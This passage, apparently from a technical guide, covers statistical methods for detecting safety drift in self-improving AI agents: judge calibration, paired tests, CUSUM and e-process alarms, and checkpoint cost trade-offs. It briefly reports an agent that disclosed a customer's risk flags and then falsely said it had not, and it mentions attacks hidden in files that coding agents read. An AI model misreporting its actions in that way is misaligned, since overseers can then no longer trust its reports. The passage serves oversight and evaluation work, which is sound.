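Zhao and colleagues recorded some unsafe answers that appeared because the agent had become more competent: a lesson had taught it the right output format. To measure how common this "format recovery" was, three annotators examined answers that changed from safe to unsafe when the agent received lessons, and assigned each change a main cause. Format recovery was the main cause of between 0% and 17.4% of the changes on BrowserART, depending on the model, and between 17.9% and 38.9% on the household tests.

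One household task was to throw an egg. The agent retrieved lessons about locating its destination, using nearby objects and following a logical order. It noted that no egg was in sight, planned to search the cabinets, and produced a valid list of commands that ended with throwing the egg. If the annotators are right, the earlier answer was safe only because its format prevented the agent from completing the task.

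An operator can't simply subtract the format cases from the rise in the unsafe rate. The 38.9% is for Claude-4.5-Sonnet, and the percentages in its row are consistent with 14 format cases among 36 newly unsafe answers. But its unsafe rate rose by only 6.7 points, or about 18 of 269 cases. If the annotators labelled every newly unsafe answer, about 18 other answers must have changed from unsafe to safe, and nobody sorted those by cause.

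Recording refusals, failed attempts and completed harmful tasks separately is more informative. For example, if refusals stay at 40% while failed attempts fall from 40% to 30% and completed tasks rise from 20% to 30%, the agent refuses as often as before but is better at doing harm. This harm is as real as harm caused by fewer refusals, but limiting the agent's tools may help more than trying to restore its refusals. The operator can also prevent much of the format problem by having the test program accept small formatting errors, so that a misplaced bracket doesn't count as caution at the first checkpoint.

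### Keeping the judge the same

A judge makes two kinds of error, and both affect the unsafe rate. Its *sensitivity* is the share of truly unsafe runs that it labels unsafe, and its *specificity* is the share of truly safe runs that it labels safe. If $p$ is the true unsafe rate, the judge will on average report

$$\text{observed rate} = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p) \times (1-\text{specificity})$$

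A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 22% of runs when the true rate is 20%, and 30.5% when the true rate is 30%, so a 10-point rise shows up as 8.5 points. This is tolerable for tracking drift as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. But if its specificity falls to 90% while the agent stays the same, the measured rate rises from 22% to 26%. In the 250-case example, the judge would flag 65 runs instead of 55, and the operator might start looking for a bad lesson that doesn't exist.

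The operator should therefore fix the judge's exact model version, prompt, criteria and settings before the first checkpoint. Precise criteria help. Baek and colleagues used yes/no questions and asked about specific facts where they could, such as whether any email disclosed an API key (a password for software) rather than whether it disclosed "sensitive information". Their judge read the agent's tool calls as well as its final message, which matters because an agent's account of its work can be false. In a refund test, one agent told a customer about the internal risk flags on her account and then reported that it had not revealed them.

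The rest of the test program needs to stay the same too. The two institutes used the same tasks, agent models, judge model and criteria, but built their test programs independently. On Singapore's tasks, one model completed 58.3% of runs both correctly and safely in Singapore's program and 35.0% in Korea's. An operator who rebuilt the test program partway through a loop could mistake a difference like this for drift.

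If the judge has to change, for example because its provider withdraws the model, the operator should run the new judge over the stored transcripts from every earlier checkpoint and redraw the whole curve. Joining the old judge's labels to the new judge's would put a step in the curve at the point of the change. In the example, a change after round 200 would require 2,750 new labels for the 11 checkpoints so far, but no new agent runs.

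### Correcting the reported rate

If the judge's error rates are known, the operator can work backwards to the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

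For the judge above, an observed rate of 30.5% gives a corrected rate of $0.255 / 0.85$, or 30%. To estimate the judge's error rates, people label a sample of transcripts and the operator compares their labels with the judge's. Overall agreement isn't enough, because when 20% of runs are unsafe, a judge that labels everything safe agrees with people 80% of the time. For comparison, Al-Tawaha and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels on about 91% of 855 pairs.

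The human labels add uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give an example of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity that reports a rate of 30%, as it would even if the true rate were zero. Estimating the true rate with an interval 10 points wide takes about 200 human labels, even with unlimited test runs. The choice of transcripts to label also matters. In the 250-case example, their variance formula favours about three truly safe transcripts for every unsafe one, because most runs are safe and errors on them affect the rate more.

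With too few labels, the correction can produce impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to the rates at which language models recommended items missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue, the study estimated specificity from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The study kept the uncorrected rates as its main result.

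In a loop, the judge's accuracy may also differ between early and late transcripts. Lee and colleagues' correction remains valid on new data if the judge's errors depend only on whether a run is truly safe or unsafe. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when they also depend on which model produced the answer. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as $J$, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and guessing scores 0. On a set of biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same error rates, a comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

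The agent could differ in a similar way between round 0 and round 400. For instance, an agent with a memory may discuss its lessons before acting, and a judge might mistake that discussion for caution. Baek and colleagues found some variation of this kind between models. In Korea's runs, the judge matched human labels on all 64 safety criteria that people checked for one model, but on only 59 of 64 for another. The sample is too small to establish a difference, but the result is a reason to check.

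The operator should have people label transcripts from an early and a late checkpoint and calculate $J$ for each. If the values clearly differ, one shared correction isn't safe, and each checkpoint needs error rates from its own transcripts. Similar values don't prove that sharing is safe, as Fiedler points out, especially when the samples are small. For most loops, it seems sensible to plot the uncorrected rate from a fixed judge and show the corrected rate beside it.

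The operator can also check for changes in the judge itself with little extra work. At each later checkpoint, the operator gives the judge the 250 stored transcripts from the first checkpoint again, mixed in with the new ones. Those transcripts stay the same, so if the judge now flags 65 of them instead of 55, and repeated passes by the original judge never varied that much, the judge has changed.

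## Telling drift from chance at one checkpoint and over many

Even with a fixed judge and a fixed test set, two checkpoints of an unchanged agent will rarely have the same number of unsafe runs. In the 400-round example, 50 of the 250 test runs end unsafely at the start. If 58 end unsafely after round 20, the unsafe rate has risen from 20% to 23.2%, and the operator has to decide whether the eight additional unsafe runs are evidence of drift.

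The *standard error* measures how far chance typically moves a rate. For outcomes that can only be safe or unsafe, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{u(1-u)}{n}}$$

where $u$ is the unsafe rate and $n$ is the number of cases. For 20% of 250 cases, this is 2.5 percentage points. A measured rate falls within about two standard errors of the true one 95% of the time, so a reading of 20% fits a true rate anywhere from 15% to 25%.

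A comparison of two checkpoints contains the errors of both:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2 + \mathrm{SE}_2^2}$$

The standard error of the difference between 20% and 23.2% is 3.7 points, so the rise of 3.2 points is only 0.9 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction, because an unchanged agent will show a difference that large only 5% of the time.

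### Re-reading the published changes

Three of Zhao and colleagues' results look quite different by this measure. The last row is their run of more than 800 web tasks.

| Model and test set | Unsafe rate | Cases | Standard error of the difference | Rise in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, hazardous chores | 24.5% to 36.4% | 269 | 3.9 points | 3.0 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet, BrowserART | 17% to 23% | 100 | 5.6 points | 1.1 |
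| Qwen3-32B, Agent-SafetyBench | about 52% to 55% | 657 | 2.8 points | 1.1 |

Only the first is clearly more than chance. Eight of the 21 before-and-after comparisons in the frozen-memory experiment exceed 1.96 standard errors when treated this way.

The 21 results are much stronger evidence together than separately. If the stored procedures had no effect, each rate would be about as likely to fall as to rise, and all 21 would rise about once in two million attempts. So something almost certainly changed, even though 13 of the comparisons are inconclusive on their own. An operator with one agent and one test set doesn't have this advantage and must get more information from each comparison.

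### Comparing the same cases pair by pair

The calculation so far treats the two checkpoints as if each had used its own cases. In fact they use the same ones, and an agent that refuses a request at the start will usually refuse it again later. Miller recommends working with the difference on each case. A case counts as +1 if it went from safe to unsafe, −1 if it went the other way, and 0 if it stayed the same. If $f$ is the share of cases that flipped in either direction and $d$ is the net change in the unsafe rate, the standard error is approximately

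$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{f-d^2}{n}}$$

Cases that stay the same add nothing to the error, so the fewer cases flip, the smaller the change that a checkpoint can reveal.

For the rise from 52% to 55%, the unpaired formula in effect assumes that about half of the 657 cases flipped, as would happen if the two outcomes on each case were independent. If only 10% flipped, roughly 43 cases became unsafe and 23 became safe. The paired standard error is then 1.2 points, so the 3-point rise is 2.4 standard errors instead of 1.1.

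Whether a 10% flip rate is realistic matters because the rise stops being significant once more than about 15% of the cases flip. Some of Zhao and colleagues' other results give a rough idea of the rate to expect. For Claude-4.5-Sonnet on household chores, the annotators' figures implied about 36 newly unsafe answers and 18 newly safe ones, or 54 flips among 269 cases (20%). Pairing raises that result from 1.6 standard errors to about 2.5, which makes it significant in this case.

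The same reasoning gives flip rates of 17% to 26% for the five models in the padding experiment, assuming that the annotators labelled every newly unsafe answer. If 20% of cases flipped, the long run's rise from 52% to 55% would be 1.7 standard errors, so the first and last rates alone are not enough to rule out chance. Settling the question would require the outcome of each case at both checkpoints, which is a good reason for operators to store and publish them.

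### How much an unchanged agent varies

Some flips occur even when nothing has changed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of variation in test scores. *Prediction noise* arises because a model can answer the same question differently on another attempt. *Data noise* comes from the choice of questions, since an equally good selection would have given a different score. The formula $\sqrt{u(1-u)/n}$ covers both. When an operator repeats a fixed test set on an unchanged agent, only prediction noise affects the change in score.

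The difference can be large. Suppose that in the 250-case test set, 40 cases always end unsafely, 190 always end safely and 20 could go either way with equal chance. On average, 50 runs end unsafely, an unsafe rate of 20%. Only the 20 uncertain cases can vary, though, so the count has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{20 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 2.2 \text{ cases}$$

The standard error at one checkpoint is 0.9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points from the usual formula. The standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is 1.3 points, so the rise from 50 to 58 unsafe runs is 2.5 standard errors, compared with 0.9 under the usual formula.

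An operator can find out which cases are uncertain by running the starting state twice. If the two runs disagree on 10 of the 250 cases, the standard error of the difference between two runs is $\sqrt{10}/250$, or 1.3 points. Estimating the error from individual cases is more reliable than estimating it from how much the totals vary. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, Wang found that the estimate based on the five totals had a variance about 500 times larger than the one based on individual questions.

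Published tests of agents suggest that the real figure often lies between the two extremes. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 60 attacks three times on an unchanged coding agent. The attacks, hidden in files and instructions that the agent used for ordinary tasks, succeeded 25, 25 and 29 times. The standard deviation of the success rate was 3.8 percentage points, while the usual formula gives 6.4. Three runs provide only a rough estimate, and results for smaller groups of attacks varied more. In one group of 10, two attacks succeeded in the first run and six in each of the others.

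*DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of repeats, from agents tested on 35 security tasks with five runs each. On average, agents passed a single run 72.2% of the time and passed both of two runs of the same task 66.6% of the time. The difference of 5.6 points is the chance of passing the first run and failing the second. The reverse is equally likely, so two runs disagree about 11% of the time even when the agent has not changed. The run-to-run noise is therefore about half of what the usual formula gives, although the proportion varied from about 40% in tasks with poisoned emails to 83% in tasks with unauthorised tools that imitated approved ones.

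The agents in that study used deterministic settings, and the variation came mainly from a second language model that played the user. Making an agent deterministic therefore doesn't make its test results repeatable.

Miller also warns against lowering a model's *temperature*, the setting that controls randomness in its output, just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under test. It can also hide drift. Suppose an agent makes a single choice between a safe and an unsafe action, and its chance of choosing the unsafe one rises from 10% to 40%. At zero temperature it would pick the safe action both times, and the checkpoint would miss the change. The test runs should therefore use the same temperature as the loop.

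### How small a change a checkpoint can detect

*Power* is the chance that a checkpoint raises the alarm when a change of a given size has occurred. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses the rule that a test with the 1.96 limit has 80% power to detect a change of 2.8 standard errors. The change has to be 1.16 times as large for 90% power and 1.29 times as large for 95%.

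In the 250-case example, the smallest change that a checkpoint would detect 80% of the time is 10 points if the two checkpoints are treated as independent, but 3.5 points if only the 20 uncertain cases contribute noise. An operator who measures the run-to-run noise may therefore find that the existing test set is good enough.

Kaplan tested two small open models before and after training them on harmful medical advice. One part of the test had 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings. The smallest change it could detect was about 3 points in a model that gave the acceptable answer 95% of the time, but 6.5 to 11 points in models that did so 63% to 85% of the time. Another part had 35 harmful requests, and the smallest changes it could detect were 11 to 23 points. Many published rises from agent loops are smaller than that, so a short list of harmful requests may miss them.

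Most of the noise came from the models, and 2% to 16% came from the judge, the program that labelled their answers. Adding test questions would therefore have improved precision more than improving the judge, although halving the smallest detectable change takes about four times as many questions.

If a checkpoint finds no significant change, the operator should report how large a change the data can't rule out. Kaplan does this with a 90% interval. Suppose the number of runs that end unsafely rises from 50 to 52 out of 250, or 0.8 points, with a standard error of 1.3 points. The interval is about −1.3 to +2.9 points, which is good evidence against a rise of more than 3 points on this test set. With the unpaired standard error of 3.6 points, the interval would extend to almost +7 points, yet both results could be described as "no significant drift".

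### A precise result on a narrow set

Low run-to-run noise shows that the operator can measure the agent precisely on these 250 cases, but not how the agent would behave on others. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each model gave the same answers on every run, the difference would be weak evidence that the second model is better in general, because another 100 questions could easily reverse it.

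The right measure of noise at a checkpoint depends on the claim. To test whether the agent has changed, an operator can use run-to-run noise, because a real change on any case is a change in the agent. To estimate how much less safe the agent has become on requests of this kind, the operator must also account for the choice of cases. The paired standard error does that, but only if the cases are a fair sample of those requests.

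The number of independent cases may also be smaller than the total number of cases. If an operator writes 50 scenarios and words each in five ways, an agent that becomes less cautious in one scenario may act unsafely in all five of its cases. If the five wordings always give the same result, the 250 cases carry only as much information as 50, and the standard error of a 20% rate is 5.7 points instead of 2.5. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The operator can avoid understating the standard error by counting each scenario as one unit and averaging over its wordings.

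No statistical adjustment can correct for a test that misses the changed behaviour. Kaplan trained one model on medical advice of which 75% was harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its rate of acceptable answers on the self-interest questions was 1.2 points lower than after training on correct advice alone (95% interval for the difference, −3.2 to +1.4). With reasoning switched off, it was 30.4 points lower. The first interval was narrow, but testing only with reasoning on would have missed nearly all of the change.

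### Repeating the test runs

Averaging $K$ runs of each case divides the variance of the prediction noise by $K$. In the example with 20 uncertain cases, four runs of the test set reduce the noise's standard deviation from 0.9 to 0.45 points.

Repeated runs do not reduce data noise, so they help less in estimating how the agent behaves on similar requests beyond the test. Miller calculates their effect for a test in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly across questions from 0 to 100%. Two runs per question reduce the total variance by a third and four runs reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

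Treating four runs of 250 cases as 1,000 cases is a mistake. The usual formula would then give a standard error of 1.3 points, which in the example is too large for the noise between repeats of the four-run test (0.45 points) and too small for the uncertainty about similar requests (still 2.4 points).

Pairing and averaging over many runs make smaller differences detectable, especially when combined. For a test of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired analysis of one run. Either method lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

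Neighbouring checkpoints can serve as repeated measurements. Wang compared two models, trained from the same starting version, on 500 software problems. With one run per problem, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors. It rose to 3.5 when Wang averaged each problem's results over five consecutive points in training. An operator can average over a loop's checkpoints in the same way without extra evaluation runs, but the average reacts more slowly to sudden changes and can hide brief ones.

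### When no run ends unsafely

The standard error formula fails when the count is zero, because it gives an error of zero. A test with no unsafe runs still leaves some room for an unsafe rate above zero. If the true rate is $u$, the chance of seeing no unsafe outcome in $m$ independent runs is $(1-u)^m$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of approximately

$$u \le \frac{3}{m}$$

If 250 runs produce no unsafe outcome, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1.2%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without an unsafe outcome.

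For very small samples, the exact calculation is better than $3/m$, but the limits are still wide. In Jin and colleagues' tests, one agent resisted all five attacks that used compromised software packages, but a true attack success rate of up to 45% would fit that result. Zeros in small categories are common in safety reports and provide little reassurance.

The $m$ runs must be independent here too. Ten safe runs on each of 25 cases show that the agent is fairly reliable on those cases, but they are not equivalent to safe runs on 250 different cases. Even for a single case, ten safe runs do not rule out a 26% chance that the next run ends unsafely.

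### False alarms over many checkpoints

A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when the unsafe rate has not changed. If each checkpoint has a 5% chance of one, the chance of at least one in 20 independent checkpoints is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

An operator who uses the usual 5% significance threshold should therefore expect to investigate an agent that has not drifted at least once during the 400 rounds. In Kaplan, each of 40 model set-ups answered the self-interest questions twice, so the true difference was zero every time. Two of the 40 differences were still significant, as expected from a 5% test.

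If the operator compares every checkpoint with the same starting run, the comparisons are not fully independent. If that run is unusually low by chance, many later checkpoints will look raised. This dependence lowers the chance of at least one false alarm to about 42%, but the alarms tend to come in groups. Several alarms in a row may therefore look like strong confirmation of drift even though the low starting run caused them all.

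Comparing every checkpoint with every other one produces even more false alarms. With 21 checkpoints there are 210 pairs, and at the 5% level about 10 would differ significantly by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six models on the same 1,497 questions and found that claims about their ranking held up only after an analysis that both paired the questions and corrected for the number of comparisons. Separate alarms for each type of harm also add comparisons. The household test set covers 12 hazards, so checking each at 20 checkpoints takes 240 comparisons and would produce about 12 false alarms.

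The simplest correction is to divide the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of planned comparisons. For 20 checkpoints, each gets 0.25%, so a change has to exceed 3.0 standard errors instead of 1.96. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but the operator has to fix the number of checkpoints in advance and will miss more small changes.

When an alarm occurs, the operator can rerun the test set on the saved state and judge the alarm only by the new runs. If the first result was a fluke, the second will probably be normal. The operator should exclude the first runs from this decision because they were selected for being high.

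A series of checkpoints can also provide evidence that a single comparison does not. Zhao and colleagues report that none of their seven household agents returned to its starting unsafe rate at any of the 13 later checkpoints. If an agent has not changed, each of its 14 readings is equally likely to be the lowest, so the first has a 1 in 14 chance of being the lowest. This pattern would be only suggestive in one model, but it is very unlikely to occur by chance in all seven.

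The evidence from the long run may be stronger than its first and last rates suggest, for the same reason. If the researchers had tested every 20 tasks and the unsafe rate had risen steadily from 52% to 55%, a straight line fitted to all 41 results would show a rise of about 2.9 standard errors, even with the larger, unpaired noise. Their conclusion that the decline is not random could well be right, but the evidence for it has to come from the whole curve. Even then, the conclusion would apply only to this run, since another loop with the tasks in a different order could drift by a different amount.

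### Adding up small rises

The easiest alarm to set is a fixed limit at each checkpoint. In the 250-case example, the operator could raise the alarm whenever 65 or more runs end unsafely. Assuming the noise given by the usual formula, an unchanged agent has about a 1.3% chance of reaching this limit at one checkpoint and a 23% chance of reaching it at least once in 20 checkpoints.

A fixed limit is applied to each checkpoint separately. If 64 runs end unsafely at each of five checkpoints in a row, it never raises the alarm, although such a streak is very unlikely if the true rate is 20%. The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries evidence from one checkpoint to the next.

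The operator begins by choosing a normal rate and a raised rate that the alarm should detect, here 20% and 30%. Each checkpoint then receives a score, which is the logarithm of how much more likely its result is at 30% than at 20%. With $x$ unsafe runs out of 250, the score is

$$s = x\ln\frac{0.30}{0.20} + (250-x)\ln\frac{0.70}{0.80}$$

The score is positive if at least 62 runs end unsafely and negative otherwise. The operator adds it to the running sum but never lets the sum fall below zero:

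$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + s_t)$$

A normal checkpoint with 50 unsafe runs scores −6.4 and usually resets the sum to zero. Without this reset, a long safe period would build up credit that could hide a later change. A checkpoint with 64 unsafe runs scores 1.1. With an alarm threshold of 4.6, the two methods compare as follows:

| Checkpoint | Unsafe runs | Fixed limit of 65 | CUSUM | CUSUM alarm at 4.6 |
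| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 64 | no alarm | 1.1 | no alarm |
| 2 | 64 | no alarm | 2.2 | no alarm |
| 3 | 64 | no alarm | 3.3 | no alarm |
| 4 | 64 | no alarm | 4.5 | no alarm |
| 5 | 64 | no alarm | 5.6 | alarm |

Real counts would scatter more than this, and one might pass 65 by chance. The CUSUM doesn't depend on that happening, and with this threshold it has about a 2% chance of a false alarm in 20 checkpoints.

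The fixed limit is better for detecting a large, sudden jump. If the unsafe rate jumps to 30%, the next checkpoint has a 93% chance of reaching the limit of 65 unsafe runs. The CUSUM has only about a 73% chance of raising the alarm at that checkpoint, because it needs 71 unsafe runs to do so from a single result. Otherwise, the alarm has to wait for another result. An operator can use both methods, with a higher fixed limit for sudden jumps, as long as the false-alarm calculation includes both.

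Setting the raised rate at 30% also means the CUSUM can miss smaller rises. If the unsafe rate rises to 23% and stays there, checkpoints average about 57 or 58 unsafe runs. That is below the break-even point of 62, so the score is usually negative and the sum keeps returning to zero. Setting the raised rate at 25% would lower the break-even point to 57 and make the CUSUM more sensitive to small rises.

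These calculations use the noise from the usual formula. Scores on a fixed test set vary less than that, so the calculations overstate the risk of false alarms. An operator who has measured the run-to-run noise can use lower limits.

### Tests that stay valid at every look

Operators don't always plan the number of checkpoints. They may add one after a strange incident or keep the loop running longer than intended. A standard 5% test no longer guarantees a 5% false positive rate if someone keeps testing until a result is significant.

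An *e-process* avoids this problem. It is a running score that starts at 1 and, if nothing has changed, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the operator decides to stop. The score works like the money of a gambler who bets that the agent has become less safe. If the agent hasn't changed, the bets are fair or worse, so the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. An operator who raises the alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however many checkpoints there are.

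In the example, the e-process keeps a score and multiplies it by how many times more likely each result is at a 30% unsafe rate than at 20%. A checkpoint with 64 unsafe runs roughly triples the score, so three such checkpoints bring it to 28, which triggers the alarm. This works even if the cases differ in difficulty, provided that their average unsafe rate is known to be 20% and the runs are independent.

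The guarantee reduces power. For a single planned look, a 5% test for a rise can raise the alarm at 62 unsafe runs, while the e-process needs 68. If the true rate is 30%, using the e-process lowers the power of that look from 97% to 85%.

A bigger problem is that an e-process that starts at round 0 is slow to detect a late change. A normal checkpoint with 50 unsafe runs divides the score by about 620. After just one of these, raising the alarm would take nine checkpoints with 64 unsafe runs instead of three. This e-process is therefore a poor choice for an agent that may be fine for 200 rounds before it changes.

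*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) presents a method for detecting changes that can begin at any time. The operator starts a new e-process at every checkpoint, in case the change begins there, and combines their scores. Normal results from before the change then have no effect on the e-process that starts with it. The CUSUM above is one version of this method, with the alarm at a score of 100 (natural logarithm 4.6).

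The guarantee also changes. With the alarm set at 100, an unchanged agent will run for at least 100 checkpoints on average before the first false alarm, which is the length of five 400-round loops in the example. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is no longer limited, because a monitor that keeps restarting will eventually raise one.

The method can also cover several possible sizes of change. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes a mixture of detectors, each tuned to a different rate after the change. An operator could give equal weight to detectors for 25%, 30% and 40%. The combined score is always at least a third of the best detector's score. With 64 unsafe runs per checkpoint, the mixture therefore needs at most one more checkpoint than the best detector alone.

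### Measuring the starting rate

All these methods compare later results with a starting rate, and the CUSUM and the e-process treat that rate as known. Suppose the operator runs the test set once at the start and gets 20%, but the agent's true rate on it is 25%. An average checkpoint then has 62 or 63 unsafe runs, just above the CUSUM's break-even point. The sum will tend to rise and eventually trigger an alarm, although the agent has not changed.

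Later checkpoints can't correct this because they all share the same starting error, so it makes sense to run the test set more often at the start than at any later checkpoint. A standard rule for comparing $k$ groups with one control gives the control $\sqrt{k}$ times as many observations as each group. For 20 later checkpoints, this means running the test set four or five times at the start. Running it five times would add 1,000 test runs to the 5,250 in the example and reduce the standard error of the starting rate by more than half. The repeats also show how often case results change between runs of an unchanged agent, so the operator doesn't need a separate experiment to measure that noise.

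Several runs on one day may not reveal the effect of changes in the equipment. When Kaplan tested the same unmodified model on different rented servers, the results varied by up to about 3 points. An operator can check for this by rerunning the saved starting state at some later checkpoints, on the same servers and in the same session as the current state. If both rates have risen by the same amount, the cause is probably the servers or an update by the model's provider, since the starting state has not changed.

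## Choosing the interval: cost against detection delay

A shorter interval finds drift sooner but takes more test runs. The two ReasoningBank experiments by Zhao and colleagues show roughly how many. The counts below assume that every checkpoint ran the full test set and that there was a checkpoint before the first task.

| Experiment | Tasks in the loop | Test cases | Interval used | Test runs per model | Test runs per model at N = 1 |
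| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household | 269 | 269 | 20 | 3,766 | 72,630 |
| Web | 106 | 757 | 10 | 8,327 | 80,999 |

The web agents therefore performed about 79 safety tests for each task they learned from. Zhao and colleagues said they stopped at 106 tasks because of the "substantial computational cost". At the same interval, all 812 web tasks would have required 62,074 test runs per model.

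Keeping all 812 and testing after every 80 tasks would have taken the same 8,327 runs. The curve would have been much longer but would have shown little detail at the start, where the household agents changed most.

### What each design costs

Suppose a test run in the 400-round example costs $0.05, including judging, and judging one live interaction costs $0.01. Both prices are invented, but a test run should usually cost more because the agent has to perform the task before the judge can read the transcript. At these prices, checkpoints every 20 rounds cost $262.50 over the whole loop, checkpoints every round cost about $5,000, and judging all 8,000 live interactions costs $80.

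One checkpoint costs 250 × $0.05, or $12.50, and live judging costs 20 × $0.01, or $0.20 a round. The two designs cost the same when

$$N = \frac{250 \times 0.05}{20 \times 0.01} = 62.5$$

At any shorter interval, the checkpoints cost more than judging everything the agent does. (Counting the checkpoint at the start raises the break-even to 74 rounds for this loop.) At an interval of 20 rounds, periodic testing costs more than three times as much as constant supervision, though operators often think of it as the cheaper option.

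With 200 interactions a round instead of 20, the break-even falls to 6.25 rounds, and checkpoints every 20 rounds become the cheaper design. At 20 interactions a round, the break-even falls to 12.5 rounds if live transcripts are long and need a stronger judge model at $0.05 each. The choice can't be made on price alone, since live judging covers only the risks that happen to come up in users' interactions.

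### How long a lasting change goes unnoticed

Suppose a change begins at a random point between two checkpoints and lasts until someone finds it. The next checkpoint is on average $N/2$ rounds away. If every checkpoint has the same power, the operator needs $1/\text{power}$ checkpoints on average before one raises the alarm, and each one after the first adds another $N$ rounds. The mean detection delay is therefore

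$$\frac{N}{2} + N\left(\frac{1}{\text{power}} - 1\right) = N\left(\frac{1}{\text{power}} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

*Shewhart control chart* (Ho, 2023), a set of lecture slides on quality control in factories, gives the same formula for the time between a production fault and the signal. The formula treats time as continuous, so it overstates the delay by about half a round when changes begin at whole rounds.

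With an interval of 20 rounds and a power of 93%, the mean delay is about 12 rounds, or about 230 interactions with the altered agent. The delay rises to 30 rounds at 50% power and 90 rounds at 20% power. Even a perfect test leaves a mean delay of 10 rounds, so once power is high, only a shorter interval can reduce the delay much further.

The formula holds only if each checkpoint has the same chance of catching a change, even one that earlier checkpoints missed. A fixed test set can break this condition, because a change that barely affects the 250 cases at one checkpoint will barely affect them at the next. Suppose half of all changes are easy to detect, with 90% power, and half are hard, with 10% power. Putting the average power of 50% into the formula gives a mean delay of 30 rounds, but the true mean is 101, because the easy changes take 12 rounds on average and the hard ones 190. An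 operator should therefore calculate the delay separately for each kind of change.

Slow drift violates the condition in the other direction, because power rises as the change grows. Suppose the unsafe rate climbs from 20% by 0.1 percentage points a round, starting just after a checkpoint, and the alarm limit is 65 unsafe runs out of 250. With checkpoints every 20 rounds, the alarm comes after about 60 rounds on average. Testing every 10 rounds doubles the cost but only shortens the average delay to about 48 rounds, whereas it would halve the delay for a sudden jump. Most of the delay is the time the drift takes to become large enough to detect. For drift as slow as in Zhao and colleagues' long web run, extra money is better spent on more cases or on a method that combines evidence across checkpoints.

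### A large test every 20 rounds or a small one every 4

A shorter interval need not add test runs if each checkpoint uses fewer cases. Running 250 cases every 20 rounds averages 12.5 test runs a round, and so does running 50 cases every 4 rounds. Weiler (1952), in *On the Most Economical Sample Size for Controlling the Mean*, derived a formula for factories that gives the sample size needed to detect a given change with the least inspection.

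A fair comparison also needs equal false-alarm rates per round. If each checkpoint raises a false alarm with probability $\alpha$, false alarms occur once every $N/\alpha$ rounds on average, so testing five times as often with the same $\alpha$ would produce five times as many false alarms. In the example, a limit of 65 unsafe runs out of 250 gives a false-alarm chance of 1.27% at each checkpoint, or one false alarm in about 1,570 rounds. For the 50-case test with a limit of 19 unsafe runs, the chance is 0.25%, or one false alarm in about 1,590 rounds. The table compares the two plans using exact binomial probabilities and the delay formula.

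| Unsafe rate after the change | 250 cases every 20 rounds: power | Mean delay | 50 cases every 4 rounds: power | Mean delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 38% | 43 rounds | 3% | 137 rounds |
| 30% | 93% | 12 rounds | 14% | 26 rounds |
| 35% | over 99% | 10 rounds | 38% | 9 rounds |
| 40% | over 99% | 10 rounds | 66% | 4 rounds |
| 60% | over 99% | 10 rounds | over 99% | 2 rounds |

The larger test detects a rise to 30% more than twice as fast as the smaller one, even though it runs a fifth as often. Most small checkpoints miss a rise that size because it adds only five unsafe runs on average, and the limit is nine above normal. Both tests easily detect a jump to 60%, so the delay depends almost entirely on the wait for the next checkpoint. The two plans are equally fast for a rise to about 34%.

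Published changes fall on both sides of that point. The rises that Zhao and colleagues measured after harmless tasks were at most 16 points, and most were well below 14, which favours the larger test. But in Cheng and colleagues' mathematics experiment, one agent's safety score fell by almost 23 points. An operator mainly worried about a sudden failure of that size, for instance after the agent rewrites its own instructions, has reason to prefer small, frequent tests.

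The calculation again takes its noise estimate from the usual formula, which puts the small test at a disadvantage. If an unchanged agent varies only half as much between runs as the formula predicts, the operator can lower the limits. By a normal approximation, the 50-case plan then detects a rise of 10 points after 3 or 4 rounds on average, compared with about 10 rounds for the larger test.

That assumes the unsafe rate rises by the same 10 points in the 50 cases as in the full 250, which it may not. If the change turns 15% of the 250 cases from safe to unsafe and 5% from unsafe to safe, the rise in a random group of 50 will typically differ from 10 points by 5 or 6. The operator can limit this risk by dividing the test set into five groups and using a different one each time, so that all 250 cases run once every 20 rounds. Each group then needs its own starting rate, since some will be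 harder than others.

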